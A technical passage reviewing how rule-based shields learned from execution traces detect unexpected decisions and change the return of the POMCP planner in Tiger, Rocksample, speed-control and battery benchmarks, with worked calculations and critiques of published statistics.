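A shield that uses this distance works only as well as the distance separates real mistakes from narrow misses. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested this on past runs of Tiger by comparing them with the exact optimal policy. For each of three values of c that were too low, they recorded 50 traces of 1,000 runs, with 2¹⁵ particles and at most ten steps per run. At the correct value of 110, the planner made no mistakes to detect.

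The evaluation of XPOMCP compared it with Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector. Both methods score every step and raise an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. XPOMCP's score is the step's distance from the rule, and its cut-off is τ. In Isolation Forest, a setting for the expected share of anomalies determines how many steps it flags.

The area under the curve (AUC) and average precision both cover the whole range of cut-offs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake scores higher than a randomly chosen correct decision, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector finds more of the mistakes. The F1 score describes a single cut-off, here the best of 100. The table lists XPOMCP's result first and Isolation Forest's second.

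| c | Wrong decisions | AUC | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.986 / 0.057 | 0.979 / 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 / 0.992 | 0.999 / 0.539 | 0.999 / 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.995 / 0.675 | 0.987 / 0.333 | 0.980 / 0.437 |

At c = 85, Isolation Forest ranks the mistakes well but still has an F1 close to zero. About 4 decisions in 10,000 are wrong, while Isolation Forest's best setting flags 1% of all steps, or 100 in 10,000. Even if those 100 included all four mistakes, 96 would be false alarms.

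At c = 65 the detector does much better because most mistakes follow one pattern, in which the agent opens a door at once without listening. At c = 40, where mistakes are too common to look like anomalies, its best setting flags half of all steps. The published F1 and error rate imply that it finds about 68% of the mistakes and that about 32% of its alarms are correct. Flagging half the steps at random would give an F1 of about 0.32, so the detector's 0.437 is only a modest improvement.

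XPOMCP's scores are high partly because Tiger is an easy case for a distance measure. Premature openings happen at beliefs near 0.50 or 0.85, which are 0.42 and 0.15 from the rule, while correct decisions that miss the rule tend to miss it very narrowly, so many cut-offs would separate the two groups. The best values of τ were between 0.045 and 0.064, and the 0.10 used in the shield also blocks openings at 0.85. The F1 scores are slightly inflated for both methods because Mazzi and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same 45 traces they tested on. AUC and average precision do not depend on that choice.

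Because only XPOMCP had the expert's template, the comparison mainly measures how much the template helps. Mazzi and colleagues say they chose Isolation Forest to quantify the benefit of high-level knowledge. The results support that use but do not show that XPOMCP would beat other methods given the same knowledge. The expert's limit alone, with no fitting, would be a more demanding baseline. In Tiger, a rule against opening below 0.90 would catch every premature opening at 0.50 or 0.85.

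### Four flagged decisions in speed control

The speed-control problem is too large for an exact policy, so Mazzi and colleagues examined the flagged decisions by hand. In the trace recorded at c = 90, four decisions were more than 0.10 from the rule for full speed. The table lists those four and the next two furthest, all decisions to drive at full speed. The last column shows the result of applying the collision formula from the 2023 paper to each belief.

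| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance from the rule | Unexpected | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.353 | yes | 12.9% |
| 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 0.309 | yes | 12.8% |
| 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 0.172 | yes | 7.3% |
| 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.139 | yes | 6.8% |
| 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 0.041 | no | 5.1% |
| 0.832 | 0.127 | 0.041 | 0.035 | no | 4.8% |

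In the first two cases the robot had little information about the segment. In the next two, its belief put most of the probability on the segment being clear, but not enough to justify full speed. Mazzi and colleagues picked τ = 0.10 after looking at these distances. Any threshold between 0.041 and 0.139 would give the same result here, because no distances fall in that range.

These distances are for the 2020 rule, which had four thresholds. The 2023 paper prints the same figures beside its two-threshold rule, although the distances for that rule should be a little larger. The distances for all four decisions exceed 0.10 under either rule.

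### Unexpected decisions and unsafe decisions

A decision's distance from the rule measures how much it disagrees with a template, not what happens after the action. It is therefore not a measure of danger, even though the decisions furthest from the rule in this table are also the most dangerous. Mazzi and colleagues treat the two as the same in passing when they describe non-optimal decisions as "unexpected by experts (i.e., unsafe)".

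An unexpected decision can be harmless. Mazzi and colleagues found 15 unexpected decisions in the four Rocksample traces with 2¹⁵ or more simulations. In all 15, the robot checked a rock it was already confident about, which does not reduce the reward. In the battery problem with c = 5, 122 of the 322 unexpected decisions came from recharging more than once at the same station, which reduces the reward but does not endanger the robot.

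A fully expected decision can also be dangerous. Because of the gap in the speed-control rule learned at c = 90, the shield allows full speed in a segment that is almost certainly lightly obstructed. This decision has distance 0, but its collision risk is 11.2%. The shield would block the last of the four flagged decisions, although its risk is lower, at 6.8%.

The difference is greatest when the template is wrong. The mistaken template that allows full speed only in cluttered segments is easy to spot in an audit of past runs. At runtime, it blocks full speed when the robot is 99% sure that the way is clear and allows full speed in heavy clutter, where only the planner's own estimates protect the robot. The robot mostly loses time, since low and medium speed remain available.

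A wrong template can do more harm when every action has a rule. Suppose an expert swapped the two doors in the Tiger template and the fitted thresholds were still near 0.847 and 0.97. After two roars on the left, the shield would block listening because the agent is too confident, and it would block the right-hand door because of the swap. The only legal action would be to open the door with the tiger behind it, and the fallback would not run because the set of legal actions would not be empty. Auditing the trace before using the shield would expose the swap, since every correct opening would appear as a serious violation.

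## When blocking an action can raise or lower return

No shield can raise the best return that a problem allows, because any policy that conforms to a shield is also available without it. The fallback action does not change this, because it is one of the agent's ordinary actions. Pinto and Fern (2017), in *Learning Partial Policies to Speedup MDP Tree Search*, make the same point about planners that search only some of the available actions. A larger set of actions at every step can never lower the optimal value.

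Let V* be the best expected return from the initial belief, and V*σ the best expected return under a shield σ. If J is the planner's expected return without the shield and Jσ its expected return with it, then Jσ ≤ V*σ ≤ V*, and

Jσ − J = (V* − J) − (V* − V*σ) − (V*σ − Jσ).

The first bracket is the return the unshielded planner loses through mistakes, and the shield can't raise return by more than this. The second is the return that even a perfect planner would lose under the shield. It is zero if the shield always leaves an optimal action legal. The third is the return the shielded planner still loses through mistakes the shield does not prevent. Return therefore rises only if the first bracket is larger than the other two combined.

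### How many roars to wait for in Tiger

Tiger is small enough to calculate these quantities exactly. This example leaves out discounting and ends the run when a door opens. Since roars from opposite sides cancel, the belief depends only on the lead, the number of roars from one side minus the number from the other. Suppose the agent listens until the lead reaches k and then opens the door on the quieter side. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it finds the treasure is

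p_k = 0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k).

The expected number of listens follows from the average movement of the lead. Each roar comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15, so the lead moves towards the tiger's side by 0.7 per listen on average. When the agent stops, the lead is k towards the tiger's side with probability p_k and k the other way with probability 1 − p_k, an average of k(2p_k − 1). The expected number of listens is therefore k(2p_k − 1)/0.7. Each listen costs 1, so the expected return is

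110·p_k − 100 − k(2p_k − 1)/0.7.

| Lead before opening | Chance of treasure | Expected listens | Tigers per 1,000 runs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.00 | 150 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 30 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.5 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 1.0 | 4.19 |

An optimal planner waits for a lead of 3 before opening a door. A shield that forbids opening at a lead below 2 doesn't change the planner's return, because it never opens a door that early. A shield that requires a lead of 4 forces the planner to keep listening at 3, which lowers its return from 5.16 to 4.19.

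These shields only restrict opening doors. The rule that Mazzi and colleagues learned from a faulty planner also blocks listening at a lead of 2, which would lower an optimal planner's return by about 1.2 in this version of Tiger. The same rule does not lower return in Mazzi's formal model, because play continues after a door opens.

### What each intervention is worth

The table compares whole policies, but a shield changes a policy one decision at a time. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) connects the two with a result known as the performance difference lemma. The paper states the lemma for Markov decision processes (MDPs), where the agent can see the state. A POMDP becomes an MDP if each belief is treated as a state, because the agent knows its belief, the expected reward for an action is the average over that belief, and Bayes' rule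 gives the next belief for each observation.

Let V(b) be the original planner's expected return from belief b. Let Q(b, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a once at b and then follows the original planner. The advantage A(b, a) = Q(b, a) − V(b) measures how much better or worse that one action is than the planner's usual behaviour. The lemma then says

Jσ − J = E[ A(b₀, a₀) + γA(b₁, a₁) + γ²A(b₂, a₂) + … ],

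where the beliefs and actions come from runs of the shielded planner. (Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, a factor that cancels here.)

The proof starts from the sum of the terms γᵗ(rₜ + γV(bₜ₊₁) − V(bₜ)) along a shielded run. Each V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum equals the return of the run minus V(b₀). The average of that difference is Jσ − J, and the average of each bracket, given bₜ and aₜ, is A(bₜ, aₜ). The cancellation requires only bounded rewards and either a discount factor below 1 or runs that end in finite expected time, so it also works for infinitely many beliefs, although Kakade and Langford assume a finite number of states.

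Now suppose the shielded planner behaves exactly like the original one except when the original picks a blocked action. If the original does so at belief b with probability β, the average advantage at b is

β · (Q of the replacement − Q of the blocked action).

Beliefs where β is zero contribute nothing, so only interventions count.

We can check this with the Tiger figures. Suppose a planner opens a door at a lead of 2, and a shield requires a lead of 3. Opening at a lead of 2 is worth 6.68. If the agent listens instead, the next roar extends the lead with probability 0.829, and opening is then worth 9.40. Otherwise the lead falls to 1, from which the original planner expects 4.99. Listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.829 · 9.40 + 0.171 · 4.99, or about 7.64, which is 0.97 more than opening. A shielded run reaches a lead of 2 about 1.21 times on average, so the shield should add 1.21 · 0.97,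 or 1.17, which matches the difference between 3.99 and 5.16 in the table.

The same calculation explains the loss from the stricter shield. At a lead of 3, opening is worth 9.40 to an optimal planner and one more listen is worth 8.58, a difference of 0.82. The shield causes this loss about 1.18 times per run, for a total of 0.97.

### Gains, losses and interventions that never happen

The sign of the difference between the two Q values determines what an intervention does to return:

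- If the planner has overrated a bad action and a better one is legal, blocking the bad action raises return. This is what happens when a planner with too small an exploration constant opens a door after one roar.
- If the blocked action was the best one under the reward function, return falls. The shield that requires a lead of 4 does this every time an optimal planner reaches a lead of 3.
- If the planner would not have chosen any of the blocked actions, return stays the same. This is the effect of requiring a lead of 2 when the planner already waits for 3. Mazzi and colleagues observed it in their own Tiger experiment, where the shield never changed a decision of the correctly tuned planner.

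Blocking a bad action can lower return if the replacement is worse. In the tiger problem, after one roar on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of −6.5. A badly written shield that blocked both opening that door and listening would force the planner to open the left-hand door, which has an expected value of −83.5.

A real planner usually makes both good and bad choices, so a single shield can cause gains and losses in the same run. For example, a planner might play Tiger optimally except that, each time it has a lead of 1, it opens the door on the quieter side with probability 0.1. Its expected return is 3.23.

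| Planner | No shield | Shield requires a lead of 2 | Shield requires a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.16 | 5.16 | 4.19 |
| Opens too early 10% of the time at a lead of 1 | 3.23 | 5.16 | 4.19 |

The stricter shield lowers the optimal planner's return by 0.97 but raises the faulty planner's by 0.96. Without a shield, the faulty planner loses 1.93 through early openings, about twice what the optimal planner loses under the shield. If a planner opened early about 5% of the time, the shield would leave its return unchanged. A rise in return is therefore weak evidence that a shield has the right threshold. The shield that requires a lead of 4 improves on the faulty planner's return, but a looser shield would have gained twice as much.

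### The penalty for unsafe events

The size of the penalty largely determines whether an unsafe action is a mistake under the reward function. Mazzi and colleagues describe large negative rewards as the only way to keep an agent out of undesired states in a standard POMDP. If the penalty is large enough, an unsafe action usually lowers return, so a planner mostly chooses it by mistake. But a planner may choose the same action under a small penalty because it correctly estimates that the risk is worth taking.

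In Tiger it is possible to calculate where this changes. Let L be the penalty for opening the tiger's door, with the treasure still worth 10. Waiting for a lead of 4 instead of 3 takes 1.46 more listens on average and raises the chance of finding the treasure by 0.0045. Each tiger avoided is worth L + 10, because the agent escapes the penalty and gets the treasure as well. The extra listening pays off only if 0.0045 · (L + 10) exceeds 1.46, which requires L to be above about 316. The other thresholds come from the same comparison:

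| Penalty for the tiger | Best lead before opening |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4.1 | 1 |
| 4.1 to 53 | 2 |
| 53 to 316 | 3 |
| 316 to about 1,790 | 4 |

At the standard penalty of 100, the shield that requires a lead of 2 does not lower an optimal planner's return. At a penalty of 1, the best policy opens a door after one roar and has an expected return of 7.35. The same shield would lower this to 6.98, and one that required a lead of 4 would lower it to 4.29.

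The table also shows that a designer who insists on a lead of 4 is treating an encounter with the tiger as a penalty of at least 316 points, although the reward function sets it at 100. If the designer does consider the tiger that bad, the shield is an improvement, even though it lowers the return measured by the planner's reward function by 0.97.

The published experiments differ sharply in this respect. In the problems of Mazzi and colleagues, unsafe events cost 100. In speed control, the reward for crossing a stretch of path is its length multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or full speed. The longest stretch has a length of 1.4, so full speed earns at most 2.8 more than low speed, which never causes a collision. A collision risk above 2.8% therefore wipes out the advantage. By the printed collision formula, all four unexpected decisions in the trace examined earlier were riskier than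 that, so replacing any of them with low speed should raise return. (The printed figures may overstate the risk. They imply that full speed at best breaks even in a clear segment, yet the correctly tuned planner still used it.)

Sheng and colleagues use much smaller penalties. In their obstacle problem, a robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 1 for each move and a penalty of 5 for a collision. The robot slides one square too far with probability 0.2. If this slide would take it into an obstacle, the expected collision penalty is 0.2 · 5 = 1. A detour of two extra moves adds a penalty of 2, ignoring discounting, so a planner that maximises reward will accept the risk. The shield forbids any action with a chance of collision, however small, so it blocks some actions that are good under this reward function.

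However, the stated penalty for an unsafe event can understate how much the event lowers expected return, because it may also cut off later rewards. In another of their problems, a robot has to refuel on the way to its goal. If its battery runs out, the robot loses only 1 per step for standing still, but it can no longer reach the goal and collect the reward of 1,000. Blocking a move that would strand the robot could therefore raise return considerably.

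Raising the penalty until POMCP avoids the unsafe event without a shield would require more simulations. Raising the tiger's penalty from 100 to 1,000, for example, would raise the correct value of c from 110 to 1,010. For a fixed difference in value between two actions, the number of simulations that try the worse one grows roughly with c², so the search would need about 84 times as many of them to tell the two actions apart. The higher penalty also would not help in simulations that happen to miss the tiger.

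### Fewer actions also change the search

The assumption that the shield leaves the rest of the planner unchanged holds only approximately for POMCP. When the shield removes an action from the root, the simulations that action would have received go to the remaining actions. This changes their value estimates, so POMCP may pick a different action even when the shield allows its original choice. The executed action may also receive more simulations, which leaves more particles for the next belief. The performance difference lemma still holds if the shielded policy includes all these changes, but the comparison must then include every changed decision, even those where the shield allowed the planner's original choice.

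How much this redistribution matters depends on how many simulations the blocked actions would have received. In Tiger after one roar, with 2¹⁵ simulations and c = 110, putting the exact action values into POMCP's selection formula gives about 15 simulations for the worse door and about 600 for the better one, so blocking both frees less than 2% of the total. By contrast, in the earlier example with c = 40 and 100 simulations, one blocked action had taken 98 of them. Redistribution matters most when the search has been concentrating on an action the shield rejects, or when many actions look about equally good. Extra simulations usually improve the estimates, but a limited number doesn't guarantee a better final choice.

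If a shield checks only the first action of each simulation, the planner can also simulate taking shortcuts that the shield will later block. Sheng and colleagues give this as a reason the planner can choose actions that lead to a lower return in the long run.

Pinto and Fern analyse the effect of pruning on search more generally. Their partial policy is a function that returns a subset of the actions for each state and depth of the search tree. If it removes a fixed share σ of the actions everywhere, a tree of depth D shrinks to (1 − σ)^D of its full size. For example, removing one action in three from a tree of depth 5 leaves about 13% of it. Pruning only the first action shrinks the tree much less, because the subtree below each remaining action keeps its full size.

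The danger is that the partial policy removes the best action. Pinto and Fern measure this by regret, the expected loss from executing the pruned search's choice and acting optimally for the rest of the D steps. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove three bounds:

- The regret is at most εD² if, at each depth, the partial policy removes the optimal action with probability at most ε. This probability refers to the states an optimal policy would reach.
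- It is at most εΔD if no single wrong action can cost more than Δ. Here ε refers to the states reached by a policy that takes the optimal action when it is available and some other remaining action when it is not.
- It is at most ΔD if Δ instead limits the average gap in value, at each depth, between the best action and the best one that remains. The average is over the states reached by always taking the best remaining action.

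The last bound follows from a version of the performance difference lemma for a fixed number of steps. The total loss is a sum of D average gaps, none larger than Δ. Unlike the other two, this bound reflects that removing the best action does little harm if one nearly as good remains.

These bounds apply to exact search in an MDP. They carry over to a shielded POMDP if beliefs serve as states and the planner searches the belief tree exactly, which POMCP does not do. They therefore limit the loss caused by the shield but don't account for POMCP's sampling errors. They can also be too loose to be useful. With Tiger's rewards rescaled, a search depth of 10 and a 1% chance of removing the optimal action, the first bound is 0.01 · 10² = 1. This is 110 points in the original units, while the best expected return is about 5. If the shield checks only the first action, no bound is necessary, because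 with exact search the regret of one decision is the difference in value between the best action and the best legal action.

Pinto and Fern also tested pruning with Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling planner that POMCP extends to partial observability. In the strategy game Galcon and the dice game Yahtzee, which both offer many actions per turn, their learned partial policies significantly improved play under time limits. Several other ways of giving the planner prior knowledge were less effective and often made it worse. This supports the idea that removing actions can raise return by making the search more efficient. But Pinto and Fern used the results of long searches to train their partial policies to keep high-value actions. A safety shield selects actions by a different criterion, so it can shrink the search and still remove the action with the highest return.

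## What rule-based shields did to POMCP's return

To measure how a shield affects return, Mazzi and colleagues needed a planner that made mistakes, so they deliberately misconfigured POMCP. In Tiger, speed control and the battery problem, they set the exploration constant c too low. In Rocksample they cut the number of simulations instead, because POMCP uses heuristics there that initially favor promising actions, which makes c matter less. The results for Tiger and speed control date from 2021, those for Rocksample from Mazzi's 2022 thesis, and those for the battery problem from 2023.

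In every experiment, Mazzi and colleagues ran the planner without a shield, fitted a rule to its trace, then reran it at the same settings with the shield on. They compared the average returns over 1,000 runs in Tiger and 100 runs in the other problems. They also counted interventions, meaning decisions that the shield changed.

### Tiger

The Tiger shield used the rule described earlier, with thresholds fitted separately for each value of c. The planner ran 2¹⁵ simulations per decision. These are the 2021 results:

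| c | Return without shield | Return with shield | Interventions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (correct) | 3.70 ± 0.62 | 3.70 ± 0.62 | 0 |
| 80 | 3.59 ± 0.63 | 3.70 ± 0.62 | 4 |
| 60 | 3.09 ± 0.67 | 3.70 ± 0.62 | 121 |
| 40 | −4.17 ± 1.10 | 3.70 ± 0.62 | 647 |

In 2023 Mazzi and colleagues replaced the two middle rows with c = 85 and c = 60, with similar results. (Their text gives 65 for the second of these, which would explain why its unshielded return, 3.27, differs from the 2021 figure for 60.)

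The shielded return is identical in every row because the learned rule leaves POMCP no choice of action and Mazzi and colleagues fixed the random seed. The shielded planner met the same doors and roars each time and took the same actions. A program that looked up the rule without searching would also have scored 3.70. The experiment shows that the template and the solver can recover a correct policy from a trace full of errors, but it gives little evidence about how a shield and a search work together.

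At c = 40, the shield added 7,875 points to POMCP's total return over 1,000 runs, or about 12 per intervention. Opening a door after one roar is worth −6.5 on average, while waiting until one door leads by two roars is worth about 4.5. Blocking a premature opening should therefore gain about 11, which is close to the observed gain. Blocking an opening made without listening gains far more, so such openings must have been rare.

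Mazzi and colleagues label the ± figures standard deviations, but they look like standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and shrink as the number of runs grows. At c = 40, a run returns about 8 if it finds the treasure and about −96 if it finds the tiger. An average of −4.17 therefore implies that about 12% of runs found the tiger, and that the standard deviation of single runs is about 33. Dividing that by the square root of the number of runs, 1,000, gives a standard error of 1.06, close to the printed 1.10.

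### Rocksample

In this version of Rocksample, the robot crosses an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks at known positions. Each move subtracts 1 from the return. Collecting a valuable rock adds 10, and so does leaving by the eastern edge, which ends the run. The robot can check any rock from any distance without penalty, but the sensor is less accurate from further away. The shield's single rule blocks the robot from collecting a rock unless it is confident enough that the rock is valuable.

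| Simulations | Return without shield | Return with shield | Time without / with shield (s) | Interventions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁴ | 13.01 ± 0.57 | 13.14 ± 0.56 | 14.29 / 17.11 | 15 |
| 2¹³ | 12.32 ± 0.58 | 12.39 ± 0.55 | 8.05 / 8.68 | 35 |
| 2¹² | 10.21 ± 0.77 | 11.98 ± 0.54 | 4.12 / 4.64 | 135 |
| 2¹¹ | 8.83 ± 0.80 | 10.25 ± 0.58 | 2.13 / 2.43 | 237 |

The shield noticeably increases POMCP's return only with 2¹² simulations or fewer. For 2¹³ simulations, Mazzi and colleagues report an increase of 0.05%, but the returns in the same row of their table work out to an increase of about 0.57%.

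With a shield and 2¹¹ simulations, POMCP did as well as it did with 2¹² simulations and no shield (a return of 10.25 against 10.21), and it took 41% less time. With a shield and 2¹² simulations, it came within 0.34 of the unshielded return at 2¹³ and took 42% less time. With only 100 runs, though, either difference in return could be off by more than a point.

Mazzi's thesis attributes the shield's small effect at 2¹³ and 2¹⁴ simulations to what the robot did after a blocked action. When the shield stopped it from collecting a doubtful rock, the robot often left the rock there, even if it might have been valuable. Planners with more simulations checked the rock again before deciding whether to collect it, a step that a shield does not add when it blocks a hasty collection.

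The thesis gives two penalties for collecting a worthless rock, −10 and −100. The 2023 article gives −100, but the results fit −10 better. With a penalty of 100, collecting a rock at a confidence of 0.8 would lose 12 points on average, and more at any lower confidence. Blocking 135 such collections in 100 runs should then save at least 16 points per run before discounting, but the shield gained 1.8. Planners with 2¹⁸ simulations also collected rocks at confidences of about 0.835, which would lose 8 points on average.

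If the penalty was 10, collecting a rock at 0.8 confidence yields 6 on average, and collecting at any confidence above 0.5 has a positive expected reward. Blocking collection between 0.5 and 0.8 therefore helps only if the robot then checks the rock again. Mazzi observed that the robot sometimes abandoned such rocks, which would explain the modest gains.

It is also not certain which rule produced these returns. Mazzi's thesis lists the same returns and run times, but with 5, 7, 52 and 65 interventions instead of 15, 35, 135 and 237. The rules differ too, because only the 2023 version had to respect the expert's limit of 0.8. Such different rules are unlikely to give identical returns, let alone identical run times, so the returns probably belong to the older rule.

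In all four rows, the 2023 intervention counts also match the number of unsafe collections in the unshielded traces. They may therefore count what the shield would have blocked in the unshielded runs, rather than what it changed in the shielded runs. Counting changes is awkward with a preemptive shield because it requires a second, unshielded search to find out what the planner would have done.

### Speed control

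The speed-control shield restricts only full speed. The robot makes 35 decisions in each run. Run times were between 10.1 and 10.5 seconds with or without the shield.

| c | Return without shield | Return with shield | Interventions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 (correct) | 24.72 ± 3.50 | 26.05 ± 3.64 | 7 |
| 90 | 18.03 ± 3.79 | 22.68 ± 3.52 | 12 |
| 70 | 4.94 ± 5.26 | 8.97 ± 4.56 | 51 |
| 50 | 0.69 ± 5.05 | 1.64 ± 4.53 | 171 |

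Return also rose at the correct value of c, unlike in Tiger. Mazzi and colleagues explain that even a well-tuned planner occasionally runs too few simulations to estimate the risk of full speed, and that the shield caught these cases.

At c = 50 the shield intervened most often but raised return the least, and Mazzi and colleagues found that the increase was not statistically significant. The planner also made many mistakes at low and medium speed, such as moving slowly along a clear stretch, and the shield had no rule against them.

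These figures appeared in both 2021 and 2023, although only the 2023 template limited the collision risk. Even the run times match to every printed digit, so the 2023 table almost certainly repeats the 2021 results. If so, the limit on risk was never tested in speed control, and probably not in Rocksample either.

### Why blocking full speed raised return

The printed rewards and collision risks allow a direct check of what full speed is worth, and Mazzi's thesis gives the same figures. The robot always moves on to the next stretch, and what it observes there depends only on the obstacles. Its choice of speed therefore affects nothing except the immediate reward. For the longest stretches, with a length of 1.4, the expected rewards are:

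| Segment | Low speed | Medium speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4 |
| Lightly obstructed | 1.4 | 2.8 − 5.6 = −2.8 | 4.2 − 11 = −6.8 |
| Heavily obstructed | 1.4 | 2.8 − 14 = −11.2 | 4.2 − 25 = −20.8 |

Medium speed has a higher expected reward than full speed in every row. The expected reward at any belief is a weighted average of the values in these rows, so full speed is never the best choice, even when the robot is certain the way is clear. The gap is wider on shorter stretches, because the extra reward for speed shrinks while the collision risk stays the same.

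If these figures are right, every blocked full-speed decision was a mistake under the reward function, and even low speed would have done at least as well. We then can't tell from the rise in return whether 91% confidence is a sensible threshold, because a shield that banned full speed altogether would have raised the return further.

However, the simulator may have used lower collision risks than the printed ones. The planner regularly drove at full speed when its belief gave a high probability that the way was clear, and sampling errors might explain this only if it happened occasionally. If the simulator's risks were lower, the published risk figures for the rules are also wrong.

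The gains are also larger than the printed model can explain. Blocking a decision gains the most when the robot would have driven at full speed through a short stretch that was certain to be heavily obstructed. Driving at low speed instead gains about 24 points. At c = 90, however, the total gain was 465 points over 12 interventions, or about 39 each. Some of that must come from chance or from changes elsewhere in the search.

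The collision counts also seem inconsistent with the returns. In their 2023 analysis of unshielded traces, Mazzi and colleagues list no failed runs out of 100 at c = 103 and one at c = 90. If the robot never crashed at c = 103, blocking full speed could only have lowered its return, yet the return rose by 133 points over 100 runs. The failure counts and the returns probably come from different sets of runs.

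### Battery management

In the battery problem, the robot follows a path of 35 segments and has a battery that holds 10 units. Each segment uses one unit with probability 0.8, and charging stations are three to six segments apart. The robot receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, −5 for each recharge, and −100 for running out of power between stations. It can't see the exact charge, and its gauge reads too high 5% of the time and too low 5% of the time.

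The rule depends on the robot's chance of reaching the next station. If that station is three segments away and bᵢ is the probability that i units are left, the chance is

0.04·b₁ + 0.36·b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + … + b₁₀.

With two units, for example, the robot is stranded if the first two segments both use power, which has probability 0.64. The fitted threshold was almost the same at all three values of c, even when the planner that produced the trace often recharged at the wrong time.

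| c | Return without shield | Return with shield | Time without / with shield (s) | Interventions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46.79 ± 0.32 | 48.82 ± 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 6 |
| 20 | 34.49 ± 1.36 | 43.04 ± 0.59 | 1.55 / 1.13 | 22 |
| 5 | 30.29 ± 1.88 | 42.52 ± 0.36 | 1.28 / 1.04 | 155 |

Mazzi and colleagues call 60 the correct value of c. Their own definition, the difference between the highest and lowest reward, would give 200. The gain at c = 60 may therefore still come from a planner that explores too little. (The returns also imply a discount factor closer to 1 than the 0.95 in the other problems, which would reduce the reward for reaching the goal to at most 17.5.)

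They attribute the gains to forced recharges, but the procedure as printed can't force a recharge. It can only block recharges that are unnecessary under the rule.

Blocked recharges could account for only part of the 1,223-point gain at c = 5. If all 155 interventions had blocked a recharge, they would have saved 775 points over 100 runs, plus a little for the time each recharge takes.

The rest apparently came from the shield keeping robots from running out of power. If the ± figures are standard errors, a single stranded robot in 100 runs would add about 1 to them. At c = 5 the figure is 1.88 without the shield, so some robots must have been stranded. With the shield it is 0.36, which is too low for even one. The program that Mazzi and colleagues ran therefore probably enforced both halves of the rule and blocked moving whenever the rule called for a recharge.

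### Which gains are statistically secure

Mazzi and colleagues tested the differences in return with a paired t-test at the 95% level, comparing each shielded run with the unshielded run that had the same random seed. They report significant gains in Tiger at all three wrong values of c. In speed control, all the gains are significant except the one at c = 50. In Rocksample, the gains at 2¹¹ and 2¹² simulations are significant.

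Some of these significance results are hard to reproduce. In Tiger with c = 80, the shield changed four decisions, so at most four of the 1,000 pairs of runs can differ. In each of those four, the agent either avoids the tiger and gains about 100 points, or finds the same treasure slightly later and loses a few. With differences like these, the paired test statistic is about 1, and significance requires nearly 2. The test could just reach significance if all four runs gained the same amount, about 27 points, but a Tiger run can't gain that amount.

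An ordinary unpaired t-test reproduces the published significance verdicts in all three problems if it treats the ± figures as standard deviations of single runs. But the Tiger calculation indicates that these figures are already standard errors. If so, the test divides by the square root of the number of runs twice, which makes the results look far more certain than they are.

Using the figures as standard errors, an unpaired test gives these results (a value of about 2 or more is significant):

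| Problem | Test statistic for each setting |
|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.1 (c = 80), 0.7 (c = 60), 6.2 (c = 40) |
| Rocksample | 0.2 (2¹⁴), 0.1 (2¹³), 1.9 (2¹²), 1.4 (2¹¹) |
| Speed control | 0.3 (c = 103), 0.9 (c = 90), 0.6 (c = 70), 0.1 (c = 50) |
| Battery | 4.9 (c = 60), 5.8 (c = 20), 6.4 (c = 5) |

Only the battery results and the worst Tiger setting pass. A paired test is more sensitive, so some of the other gains may be real. But the speed control gain at the correct setting would be significant only if the paired returns had a correlation of about 0.98, which would require the two sets of runs to be almost identical. The published averages don't show whether they were.

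### How much of the damage the shields repaired

Mazzi and colleagues express each gain as a percentage of the absolute value of the unshielded return, so a small gain can become a large percentage when that return is close to zero. In speed control, the 136.5% increase at c = 50 is less than one point, while the 5.4% increase at c = 103 is 1.3 points.

The bad setting lowered each planner's return, and a more informative measure is how much of that loss the shield recovered. The table compares each damaged planner with the unshielded planner at the best setting tested, which for Rocksample is 2¹⁴ simulations. The last column is only a rough guide because the intervention counts are in doubt.

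| Problem and setting | Return lost | Recovered by the shield | Share recovered | Published increase | Gain per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, c = 40 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 100% | 188.7% | 12.2 |
| Battery, c = 5 | 16.5 | 12.2 | 74% | 40.4% | 7.9 |
| Battery, c = 20 | 12.3 | 8.6 | 70% | 24.8% | 38.9 |
| Speed control, c = 90 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 70% | 25.8% | 38.8 |
| Rocksample, 2¹² | 2.8 | 1.8 | 63% | 17.2% | 1.3 |
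| Rocksample, 2¹¹ | 4.2 | 1.4 | 34% | 16.0% | 0.6 |
| Speed control, c = 70 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 20% | 81.5% | 7.9 |
| Speed control, c = 50 | 24.0 | 0.9 | 4% | 136.5% | 0.6 |

The shield recovers all of the lost return in Tiger, where its rules cover every action. In speed control, it recovers less as c falls, because more of the planner's mistakes involve speeds that have no rule.

In speed control and the battery problem, correcting c would have raised return more than adding a shield did. In speed control, the unshielded planner scored 24.7 with the correct c, compared with 22.7 for the shielded planner at c = 90. The shield is more useful when nobody knows that c is wrong, or when the robot's computer is too slow to run more simulations, as in Rocksample.

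As in the detection tests, Mazzi and colleagues did not try the expert's limit on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from learning thresholds from the trace.

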